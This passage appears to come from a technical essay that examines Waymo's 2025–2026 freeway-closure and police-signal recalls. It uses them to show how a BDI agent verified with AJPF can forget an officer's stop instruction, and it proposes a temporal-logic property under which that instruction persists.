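An agent can satisfy this and still enter closed lanes far too often if its sensing software reports *collision_imminent* whenever a lorry drifts slightly. Waymo hasn't published what the "other hazards" were, so nobody outside the company can tell whether this exception would have applied.

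The problem returned in the autumn, when three Waymo cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame and another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. CBS News reports that, in the department's view, the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective measures. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in other states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). When Waymo announced a recall on 20 November, it said it was still working on the remedy. The published accounts don't establish whether the cars failed to detect the closures or detected them and drove in anyway.

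None of the three recall reports from 2025 and 2026 cited here mentions the validation layer. The layer may have approved the paths, lacked the relevant rule, or received the same incorrect information about the road as the rest of the system. Replacing it with a verified agent would not fix the last of these problems.

### An officer hidden from view

Waymo issued a second recall on the same day, over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. A Reuters report in The Straits Times describes a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of the filing on the car site AutoSpies, dates the collision to 8 May 2026. The car had stopped at the officer's signal, but when passing traffic blocked its view, the junction looked clear, so it moved forward and hit another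 vehicle.

The car recognized the signal and obeyed it at first, so the known facts suggest that the fault lay in how it stored the instruction. An ordinary BDI agent could easily make the same mistake. When the officer disappears from its percepts, the agent deletes the belief *officer_stop* and loses the directive to stay stopped. It could then drive off, and the must proof would still succeed.

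A better property makes the instruction last until the officer cancels it:

□((B *officer_stop* ∧ A *hold*) → (B *officer_waves_on* R ¬A *proceed*))

Once the agent has stopped for the officer, it may not proceed until it believes the officer has waved it on. AJPF would find the forgetful agent's mistake, provided the environment model allowed the officer to disappear from view. But this property also allows an agent to wait forever after the officer has left. The programmer would have to decide what else can end the instruction, such as the traffic lights coming back into use, and add it to the formula.
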